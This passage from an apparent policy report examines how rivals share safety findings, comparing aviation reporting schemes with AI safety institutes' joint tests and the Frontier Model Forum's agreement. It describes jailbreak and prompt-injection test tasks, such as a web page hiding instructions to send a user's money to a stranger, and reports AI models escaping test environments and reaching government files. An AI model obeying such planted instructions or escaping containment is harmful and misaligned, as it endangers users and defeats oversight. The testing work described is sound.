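The FAA responded to this hazard in 1981 with the sterile cockpit rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation while taxiing, taking off and landing, and during most other flying below 10,000 feet. NASA says the reporting system contributed considerably to the rule and was also the source of the term "pilot monitoring". Airlines used to call the pilot who was not at the controls the "pilot not flying", which suggested that this person had nothing to do.

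NASA is describing its own success here, and the FAA might have written the sterile cockpit rule without the reports. But the example does show the steps needed to turn a finding into a rule. The co-pilot supplied the fact, NASA made it safe to share and easy to compare with others, and only the FAA could require every airline to change.

### Pooling the airlines' own records

Crews can report only what they notice, but aircraft also record their speed, height and position. An airline may find in these records that its flights often approach a particular airport too fast. It can't tell from its own records whether it has a training problem or whether every airline has the same difficulty there.

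The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007. The programme combines the FAA's data with airlines' confidential records, manufacturers' data and public sources. The FAA funds it, but MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the airlines' records. MITRE de-identifies the data, and the programme does not use them for punishment. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, describes MITRE as a trusted third party. An AI body might use a similar intermediary.

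By April 2019 the participants included 47 airlines, 88 operators of business aircraft and five manufacturers, according to NBAA (2019). MITRE has since extended the programme to helicopters and reports more than 165 partners in general aviation, which covers private, business and training flights.

The nuclear and aviation systems protect their sources in different ways:

| System | Who supplies the information | Who can see it | How it protects the source |
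|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | National co-ordinators | Approved users in regulators, companies and research bodies | Closed to the public |
| WANO peer review | Visiting experts from other operators | The operator under review and WANO | Confidentiality among members |
| ASRS | Individual pilots, controllers and other staff | Anyone, once NASA has de-identified it | No names, and limits on FAA discipline |
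| ASIAS | Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA | Participants use the combined results | MITRE holds the airline data and removes operators' details |

### Did sharing make flying safer?

Between 1998 and 2008, the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This decline cannot be credited to ASIAS, which started in October 2007 and so existed for at most the last 15 months of the period.

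The Foundation credits an earlier partnership of government and industry, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which analysed safety data, chose effective and affordable improvements, and got airlines to commit to making them. The timing of its work fits the fall much better. However, airlines were also replacing old aircraft and installing better warning equipment in these years, and no comparable group of airlines went without the team's improvements. The 83 per cent fall is too large to dismiss, but it is unknown how much of it came from sharing.

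The ASRS had already been running for 22 years when this period began, so it can't by itself explain why the risk fell so quickly after 1998. It may still have helped, since lessons accumulate. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable.

A researcher could test ASIAS by comparing how often operators' flights made dangerously fast approaches before and after they joined. Because operators joined at different times, those that had not yet joined could serve as a comparison group. This would be a better test than counting crashes, which are too rare, but the researcher would have to account for the fact that the most careful operators may have joined first. For now, the strongest evidence for the aviation systems comes from individual hazards where reports contributed to a particular rule or procedure.

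### How far the aviation comparison holds for AI

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He argued that companies have often tried to help one another with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Aviation is a precedent for competitors sharing safety information, but whether the same arrangement would work for AI depends on what the two industries have in common.

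Airlines buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and land at the same airports. The crew that nearly hit the mountain in 1974 had found a danger to everyone who flew that approach. Frontier developers build their own models, so many faults will be specific to one company. But some will be shared, as in exchange A, where one method defeats several companies' safeguards. Nuclear operators can learn from each other even when their equipment differs. Human performance played a part in 62 per cent of the IRS reports from 2015 to 2017, and a lesson about skipped checks or poor training applies to many kinds of reactor. An AI company could likewise learn from a competitor's badly configured test environment.

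The comparison is weaker on regulation. The FAA funds both American schemes and can turn a finding into a rule for every airline it regulates, but no authority can order every frontier developer in the world to fix a flaw. The FAA's promise not to use reports for discipline is valuable because pilots have more reason to fear the FAA than any other body. An AI company may worry more about customer lawsuits or action by another country's government, and one regulator's promise would not protect it from either.

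Harm from AI can also be harder to trace than a plane crash. A crash is impossible to hide, and investigators looking into the TWA crash uncovered the earlier near miss as well. If criminals use a model to write malicious software, the victims may never learn which model was used, or that one was used at all. A developer that keeps a near miss to itself is therefore less likely than an airline to be found out later. The effect of sharing would also be harder to measure, because AI has no equivalent of deaths per flight.

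De-identification works well for a pilot whose report is one of nearly 9,000 in a month, but it would work much less well for an AI company because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The nuclear approach of keeping the detail and restricting who can read it may suit AI companies better. The aviation approach would suit their employees, who could report a problem without waiting for their company's approval. Most ASRS reports come from individuals, while Lehane was talking about cooperation between companies.

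The largest difference is that frontier developers compete on safety. The airline that knew about the approach to Dulles had little to gain from another airline's crash, but it had no way to pass on the warning. A frontier developer can win a bank's business because its model is harder to trick than a competitor's, so a competitor's embarrassing failure may bring it customers. In the four-firm example, a firm's loss from a rival's accident would then fall from 100 towards zero, or even become a gain, and its reason to share without getting anything back would weaken or disappear. Developers would still have that reason to share warnings about catastrophic failures if they expected a disaster serious enough to make governments restrict all of them. The reason is much weaker for ordinary flaws that make one product look worse than another.

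## The international network of AI safety institutes

Government testing offices don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than competing developers to keep findings from one another. Ten of them belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which is the closest thing AI has to the Egmont Group, through which national financial intelligence units share information. The network's members have published three joint tests of AI models and a guide to good testing practice. They have published much less about exchanging confidential results, and the clearest example of such an exchange began between two members before the network existed.

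### From Seoul to San Francisco

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that they would cooperate on AI safety science. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) included Germany and Italy, but not Kenya or China. According to Digital Policy Alert, they intended to support AI safety institutes and to share resources and data.

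The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members plan to share results from their research and domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so each government can decide what to share.

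In the earlier example of Norway and Portugal, Portugal's financial intelligence unit had to explain any refusal. A Network member can ignore a request without breaking any rule, because the mission statement sets no duty to answer, no deadline and no penalty. It also has no rule about what a recipient may do with another member's results.

### Ten members with unequal powers

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports of the three joint tests to work out what each member did. The members' contributions varied widely:

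| Member | Office | Part in the joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department, with outside researchers | Ran its own tests in the second and third |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Translated and analysed; no record of running models |
| European Union | European Commission's AI Office | Ran hacking tests in the third |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Ran its own variation of the third |
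| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ran Japanese tests in the second |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | Wrote fraud tasks for the third; no record of running models |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Helped lead the first, led the second and half of the third |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Ran its own variations of the third |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Helped lead the first, led the other half of the third |
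| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Helped lead the first; absent from the third |

The members also differ in what they can demand from a company. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can use the EU's AI Act to require information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. AISI tests models before release only because developers let it, and CAISI also relies on agreements with companies. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for the US government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power for tests.

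Membership adds nothing to these powers. If a company refuses to show its model to Kenya's institute, the Network can't make it do so.

China is the most important country missing from the Network, since its companies also train advanced models. The mission statement gives no criteria for admission and doesn't mention China, so it's unclear whether the members excluded China or China chose to stay out. Chinese researchers take part in other forums. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a scientific meeting in May, names people from Fudan University and Huawei alongside one from Japan's institute. The American and Chinese governments also have a separate dialogue on AI. But if a member discovered an attack that worked on both American and Chinese models, as in exchange A, it couldn't warn a Chinese counterpart through the Network.

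### Do safeguards work in Kiswahili?

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members carried it out. The paper doesn't list the United States among the participants, although Adan and colleagues count it as one.

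Singapore's institute led the work and chose two models that anyone could download and run, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. It started with 699 English prompts from public test sets. Some were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations. Others were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. The participants translated the prompts, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

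Singapore ran the prompts through both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the same answers, and their verdicts overrode the model's. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results.

On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 per cent. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and for at least one of them, only about half of the answers to jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

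The judging model was unreliable, disagreeing with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The disagreement was often over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The answer gave practical advice about the hair and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judging model accepted this because of the warning, but the human judge decided the answer encouraged the test.

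Each language had only a few human judges, and most results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little. A translated prompt could also fail to test what it was meant to test. The Canadian team judging the Cantonese answers found that a supposedly illegal request involving T. S. Eliot's works was legal in Canada, where the copyright on them had expired in 2016.

Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which one did worse. This does little to protect the developers' reputations, because anyone can download the models and repeat the tests with the public prompts. Other developers can also run the prompts on their own models, so the prompts are more useful to them than the scores. Sharing the prompts doesn't reveal any company's secrets.

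### Agents that fail safely

The third joint test, which the members published at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, examined agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues call it the largest test Network members had run (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Singapore led a study of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led a study of hacking.

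For the first study, the participants prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contains a password, or reading a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no money could move.

To pass, an agent had to refuse the criminal tasks and handle the innocent ones safely. The larger model passed 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than those in the multilingual test, but by themselves are a poor measure of danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks.

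Canada's analysts noticed that agents could also seem safe because they were incompetent. When an agent began something harmful, it often finished the job in English but only part of it in Farsi, because it couldn't operate the translated tools. The analysts expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A year later, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested seven newer agents on ordinary tasks in ten languages and found that all of them did worse than in English. The study didn't test safeguards, but its results suggest that some of this accidental protection remains, and that developers could remove it by making their agents more useful.

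In the hacking study, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They changed one condition at a time to learn how much the set-up affects the score. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small chunks of text), produced almost no extra successes.

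They also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one exercise referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. A government that relied on those scores might underestimate how dangerous a model is. Every institute that uses the same exercises can benefit from such a finding, and no company has a reason to keep it secret.

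The models in the third test are anonymous, which makes the report harder to check. In their analysis, Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse when they made its output more random and that Model F was unaffected. In their list of key findings, the two models are swapped. The detailed results support the first version, but an outsider who doesn't know which models they tested can't rerun the experiment to find out which is right.

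### Who can check a result

Taking part in joint testing doesn't give every member the ability to run tests itself. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from judging answers in the second exercise to writing ten fraud tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

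A network that passes on findings needs members that can reproduce them. If Singapore told Kenya that a widely used model helped with phishing in Kiswahili, Kenya's staff could judge the model's answers better than Singapore's could. But without access to the model and enough computing power, they couldn't check how often it helped. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, isn't a member of the network.

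Publication is also slow. The second exercise took place in February 2025, and the members issued its evaluation report in June. Four months is acceptable for a study of methods but would be too long for an urgent warning.

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. Since then, the members have concentrated on guidance. In February 2026 they published points of agreement, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and describing its methods well enough for others to repeat it. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not agreed on what information evaluators should share or withhold.

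The members met again in Seoul later that year, when they completed their first best-practice document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and finding errors. On the question about sharing, Canada's institute published its own answer, which argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details of jailbreaks and test material on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is sensible advice for publication, but another developer or government would need the withheld details to fix a flaw, and AISI's summary describes no confidential channel for sharing them.

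### When Britain told America about Claude

The British and American institutes have shared test results as well as methods. In 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared the results with its American counterpart under a partnership between the two. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Late that year, the two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

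These tests produced results about named models, whereas the reports on the Network's second and third exercises don't show which model got which result. The tests also depended on two governments and two companies all wanting them, and by 2026 this was no longer certain.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for everyone. According to the company, the government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Associated Press reported that the government lifted the restrictions weeks later, but only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Although the government may have had good reason to act, a developer that saw a competitor lose its newest products over one finding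 might hesitate to tell any government about a similar flaw of its own.

In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

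Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. An American official said this was policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* carries Bloomberg's account, in which a British official confirmed the request.

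The policy lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

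Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and coordinates the Network, yet it had to lobby Washington for access to American models. Kenya or Canada would probably find it harder to get access. Bloomberg's and the Telegraph's accounts of the dispute describe talks between the British and American governments and the companies, and mention no role for the Network.

### What an institute may pass on

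If AISI tests an unreleased American model and finds that it can plan a serious attack on a power grid, AISI can tell the developer, but it is much less clear whether it can tell the network's other nine members.

The developer gave AISI access voluntarily and can refuse it next time. If AISI sent the result to nine governments without the developer's agreement, it might warn them of one problem but lose access for years of future tests. Originator control would help, but the developer would have to trust every recipient to follow it, and unlike the Egmont Group, the Network cannot disconnect a member that breaks the rules.

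Trade secrets make the company more cautious, as in exchange B, because some recipients may want to help developers in their own countries. AISI could leave out the scores and report only that a new model is dangerous to power grids. Other governments would then know what to protect, though they would have to take AISI's judgement on trust.

Some results may also contain government secrets. An evaluator may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, and a detailed report could reveal that knowledge. Close allies can handle such a report under their existing security agreements. The ten-member network would need common clearances and secure systems, which its founding statement doesn't provide.

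The Network is based on a statement of what its members "intend" and "plan" to do, rather than a treaty, which could create a duty to share. Each office answers to its own government, whose priorities can change for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In December 2025, the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI. US officials were unhappy about Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

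### A name without "safety"

The Network took its present name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which has to keep pace with the technology.

The Network's earlier work supports this explanation. Its members had been studying test methods since the first exercise, and both Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues state that the results were not their main concern. The new name, which refers to measurement, describes those exercises more accurately than the old one.

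The renaming can also be read as a sign that the members were retreating from safety. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The United States had already removed the word from its institute's name in 2025, and did the same with a related consortium of companies and universities in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes these changes as a continuing shift under President Trump. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

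The members' language also changed. In the 2024 mission statement, they wrote about advancing AI safety and minimising harm. The British announcement from San Diego uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name and presents public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

On this evidence, the Network's stated purpose changed more than its work. Its members still test for fraud and hacking, and Canada's institute still writes about weapons. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The country missed the third exercise, but in 2026 its standards agency, NIST, published the Network's points of agreement on its website. The risk of the new focus is that members could keep improving their measurements without agreeing on whom to warn about an alarming result.

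### After the incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia and the United States both belong to the Network, and a finding about how the model got out would have helped every member that tests agents.

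There is no public sign that the Network played any part in the response. AISI published a report on its own test runs in August, but did so as a national institute. The members may have talked in private, but they have not published a joint warning or a common account of the causes. The best-practice topics that AISI lists do not include how to contain a model during a test, though the members plan further guidance on agents.

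On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, had suggested building on existing bodies. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she called the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and proposed linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

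The Network's ten testing offices already have working relationships that a new body would take years to build. But the Network could keep a register of incidents only if governments first collected reports in their own countries and then agreed to share them. The United States has begun the first step. On 9 October a new American task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The Network's mission statement would not oblige the United States to share such a report with Australia, even if the incident involved an Australian government website.

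## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Frontier developers can also warn one another directly, without waiting for a government to pass on a report. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety findings. The Forum says the arrangement works, but it hasn't published the agreement or any figures.

### Who belongs to the Forum

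Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had the same six members (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to summer 2026, shows no announcement of a newer member.

Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations, but it says it doesn't lobby. Besides running the sharing agreement, it publishes guidance on testing and security. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

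According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wanted to join had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, had a record of taking safety seriously and would contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best current model.

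Several major developers are outside the Forum, including xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Forum hasn't said whether any of them applied. If a member discovers an attack that works on every developer's models, it can't use the agreement to warn these companies.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement has three categories. The examples in the middle column come from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and those in the last column are invented.

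| Category | The Forum's examples | What a member might send |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, misleading inputs, tampering with training data | A coded phrase that makes several models explain how to produce a nerve agent |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | The network addresses of a group that is trying to steal a model |
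| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; acting without human control | A warning that a model can now break into a type of system that earlier models couldn't |

Exchange A, in which a developer sends others a method that defeats several companies' safeguards, fits the first category exactly. The subject of exchange B, the dangerous-capability scores of an unreleased model, fits the third, but the Forum hasn't said whether members share such results before releasing a model. If they wait until release, competitors can run the tests themselves, so the warning loses most of its value. The release date in exchange C doesn't fit any category, although the safety fault that caused the delay could.

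The Forum describes the agreement's scope as narrow, covering risks to national security and public safety. If several companies' chatbots encouraged patients to stop taking their medication, the finding would probably fall outside it. A badly configured test environment is harder to classify. The fault is in the company's own systems, and the Forum's examples of flaws all concern attacks on models. But a model that gets out of such an environment may also have shown that it can act without human control, which is a capability of concern.

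### Who sends and who receives

The Forum reached the agreement 20 months after its launch. For about a year, it worked with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections. It also held trial briefings, which helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The briefings tested whether the Forum could reach the right people, but they were a weak test of whether companies would share secrets, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the material.

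Suppose Microsoft's testers now find that hiding a request inside a spreadsheet formula defeats their model's safeguards. Nothing in the Forum's description obliges Microsoft to tell anyone. If it chooses to, it can use the Forum's private channel, and testers at the other five companies can try the formula on their own models. Many details of this process are unknown:

| Question | What the Forum has made public | What remains unknown |
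|---|---|---|
| Who may submit a finding? | Member companies | Whether an employee needs the company's approval |
| Who receives it? | Only member companies | Whether all six get every finding, or the sender can choose |
| Must a member share? | No, sharing is voluntary | Whether a member that never shares still receives findings |
| How do members protect the material? | A secure, confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law | Who checks each message, and whether anyone removes the sender's name |
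| What may a recipient do with it? | Nothing specific | Whether the sender must agree to a new use |
| What happens after a leak? | Nothing | Whether there is any penalty |

The third row matters most for the incentive to share, because in the earlier four-firm example, firms gained from sharing only when those that contributed nothing received nothing. The fifth row matters most for exchange B, where the finding is also a trade secret.

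Governments don't receive findings through the agreement, although the Forum's founders wanted them to. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes its mandate as a trusted mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government". In February 2026 it still listed channels to governments as a goal, to be pursued "as needed".

Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI, its AI testing office. But each company decides separately whether to report a finding, so the government may hear about a flaw in one model without learning that five other companies are already fixing it in theirs. The governments of Britain, Japan or Kenya would need their own channels.

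### What an outsider can verify

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said these had helped companies make their models safer.

None of these examples is a dangerous-capability result (exchange B), the kind a company would lose the most by sharing. Members may have shared such results too, since the Forum's general statement covers all three categories.

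Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a medical student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin damages the liver. The Forum said it hoped to publish more about this work later in 2026. Its publications list has no title on dual-use prompts yet, though a July brief on multilingual testing for weapons and hacking risks may draw on the same material.

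Outsiders can check that the Forum exists, who its members are and what guidance it publishes, but not how many findings members shared, how serious the findings were, how quickly they arrived or whether anyone fixed a model because of them. The Forum's statement would be true whether members exchanged hundreds of urgent warnings or a few files of old jailbreaks. Its members also fund it and benefit from appearing responsible. The statement is therefore good evidence that some sharing took place but weak evidence that the sharing made much difference.

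A better measure than the number of findings shared would be how many led a recipient to change a model or safeguard, and how long that took. Meserole argues that channels for frontier AI should focus on "signal rather than volume". One method that gets biological weapons advice out of six models is worth more than 500 jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear.

The Forum could publish totals without exposing anyone, as NASA does for its aviation reports and alerts. With only six members, it would have to be careful about details, but a yearly total for each category would reveal very little about any one company. The Forum has not published an update on its sharing since February 2026, even though several members disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments.

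### Rivals against copying

The best-documented exchange through the Forum concerns companies that copy its members' models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's ability, often at a fraction of the cost of developing that ability from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to a competitor's model on a large scale, in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

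Suppose a thousand accounts ask an American model for worked solutions to programming problems, day and night. Each looks like a busy customer, but they all ask the same style of question and pay with the same few cards, which suggests that one organisation is collecting training data. The developer closes the accounts, and the organisation opens new ones with a competitor. If the first developer shares the card details and the pattern of questions, the competitor can recognise the new accounts within hours instead of weeks. Security companies have long exchanged this kind of information about hackers.

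OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the rest of the account depends on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The account is still stronger evidence than the Forum's progress update provides for any other exchange, because a named participant confirmed an exchange on a specific subject.

The companies had been making similar complaints for months. In a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google published a report on attempts to extract its models the same day. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation. The timing suggests that members were already discussing the problem, although a shared concern and a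 busy month in Washington could also explain it.

It is uncertain how much damage distillation does. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials put the loss at billions of dollars a year in profit, but the source was relaying other people's findings. The three American companies haven't shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

Even this exchange was limited because, according to Bloomberg's sources, the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to tell one another. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* uses the case as an example of legal doubt narrowing cooperation that policymakers support.

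### Property and embarrassment

The companies present distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Meserole told Congress that distillation copies a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A foreign government could then use the copy for hacking, and if the copy's developer releases it openly, criminals can run it on their own machines, where no company can cut them off. This danger is real, because safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a pathogen offer little protection if a nearly equal copy lacks them.

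The members have an equally clear commercial interest in sharing warnings about distillation. Most Chinese models are free to download, while the American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and need paying customers. Warnings about distillation protect the members' property and make the sender look like a victim, whereas a warning about a failed safeguard makes the sender look careless.

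In the earlier four-firm example, sharing a finding cost its owner 2. Suppose a cheap copy of any firm's model would take customers worth 20 from each of the four firms, and a warning lowers the chance of a successful copy by 15 percentage points. The warning then saves its sender 3 on average, which is more than the 2 it cost to share, so the sender gains even if no other firm shares anything in return.

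Now suppose the finding is that the firm's own model gives dangerous advice. There is a one in ten chance that a recipient leaks it, and the firm would then lose a contract worth 50. The expected cost of sharing rises from 2 to 7, and the firm gains nothing when its rivals repair their models.

Shutting out firms that don't share would help less than it seems. A firm that received nothing from its three rivals would lose 18, far more than 7, but it could avoid being shut out by sending regular warnings about copying while hiding the embarrassing finding.

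The public record is consistent with firms sharing more readily when the threat is to their property. A member explicitly confirmed the distillation exchange, while the Forum describes the sharing of jailbreaks only in general terms. When Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on what companies may share, he said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

However, the Forum says that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and some of these may have worked on the sender's own model. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a dispute with Chinese competitors than about a routine warning between safety teams, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw until everyone has fixed it. The difference in how much companies share about these two subjects may therefore be smaller than the difference in publicity.

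To settle the question, someone with access to the members' records would have to compare how many findings of each kind the members discovered, how many they shared and how long they waited to share them. It would be especially useful to know how often a company reported a failure of its own model before outsiders found it.

### Who controls the channel

The Forum's members fund and govern it, and decide what to send through it. No outsider has a vote on its board. When the founders launched the Forum, they promised to set up an advisory board with people from a range of backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum still promised a global advisory board in a 2024 version of *Our mission*, but the current version doesn't mention one.

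This arrangement would let members protect themselves by defining a reportable finding narrowly, admitting only companies they like, and citing the Forum whenever a government proposes something stricter. There is no public evidence that they have done so. But Meserole did advise Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, which would preserve the Forum's position. He argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting from nothing. That is plausible, though it applies less to companies and governments that the existing channels leave out.

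Three months later, three of the Forum's members were planning a new body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

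The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, certifying auditors and reporting safety incidents, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House plan for it stalled. Nobody has said how the authority would enforce its standards or divide the work with the Forum.

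On 29 September six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which they agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The three arrangements have different participants:

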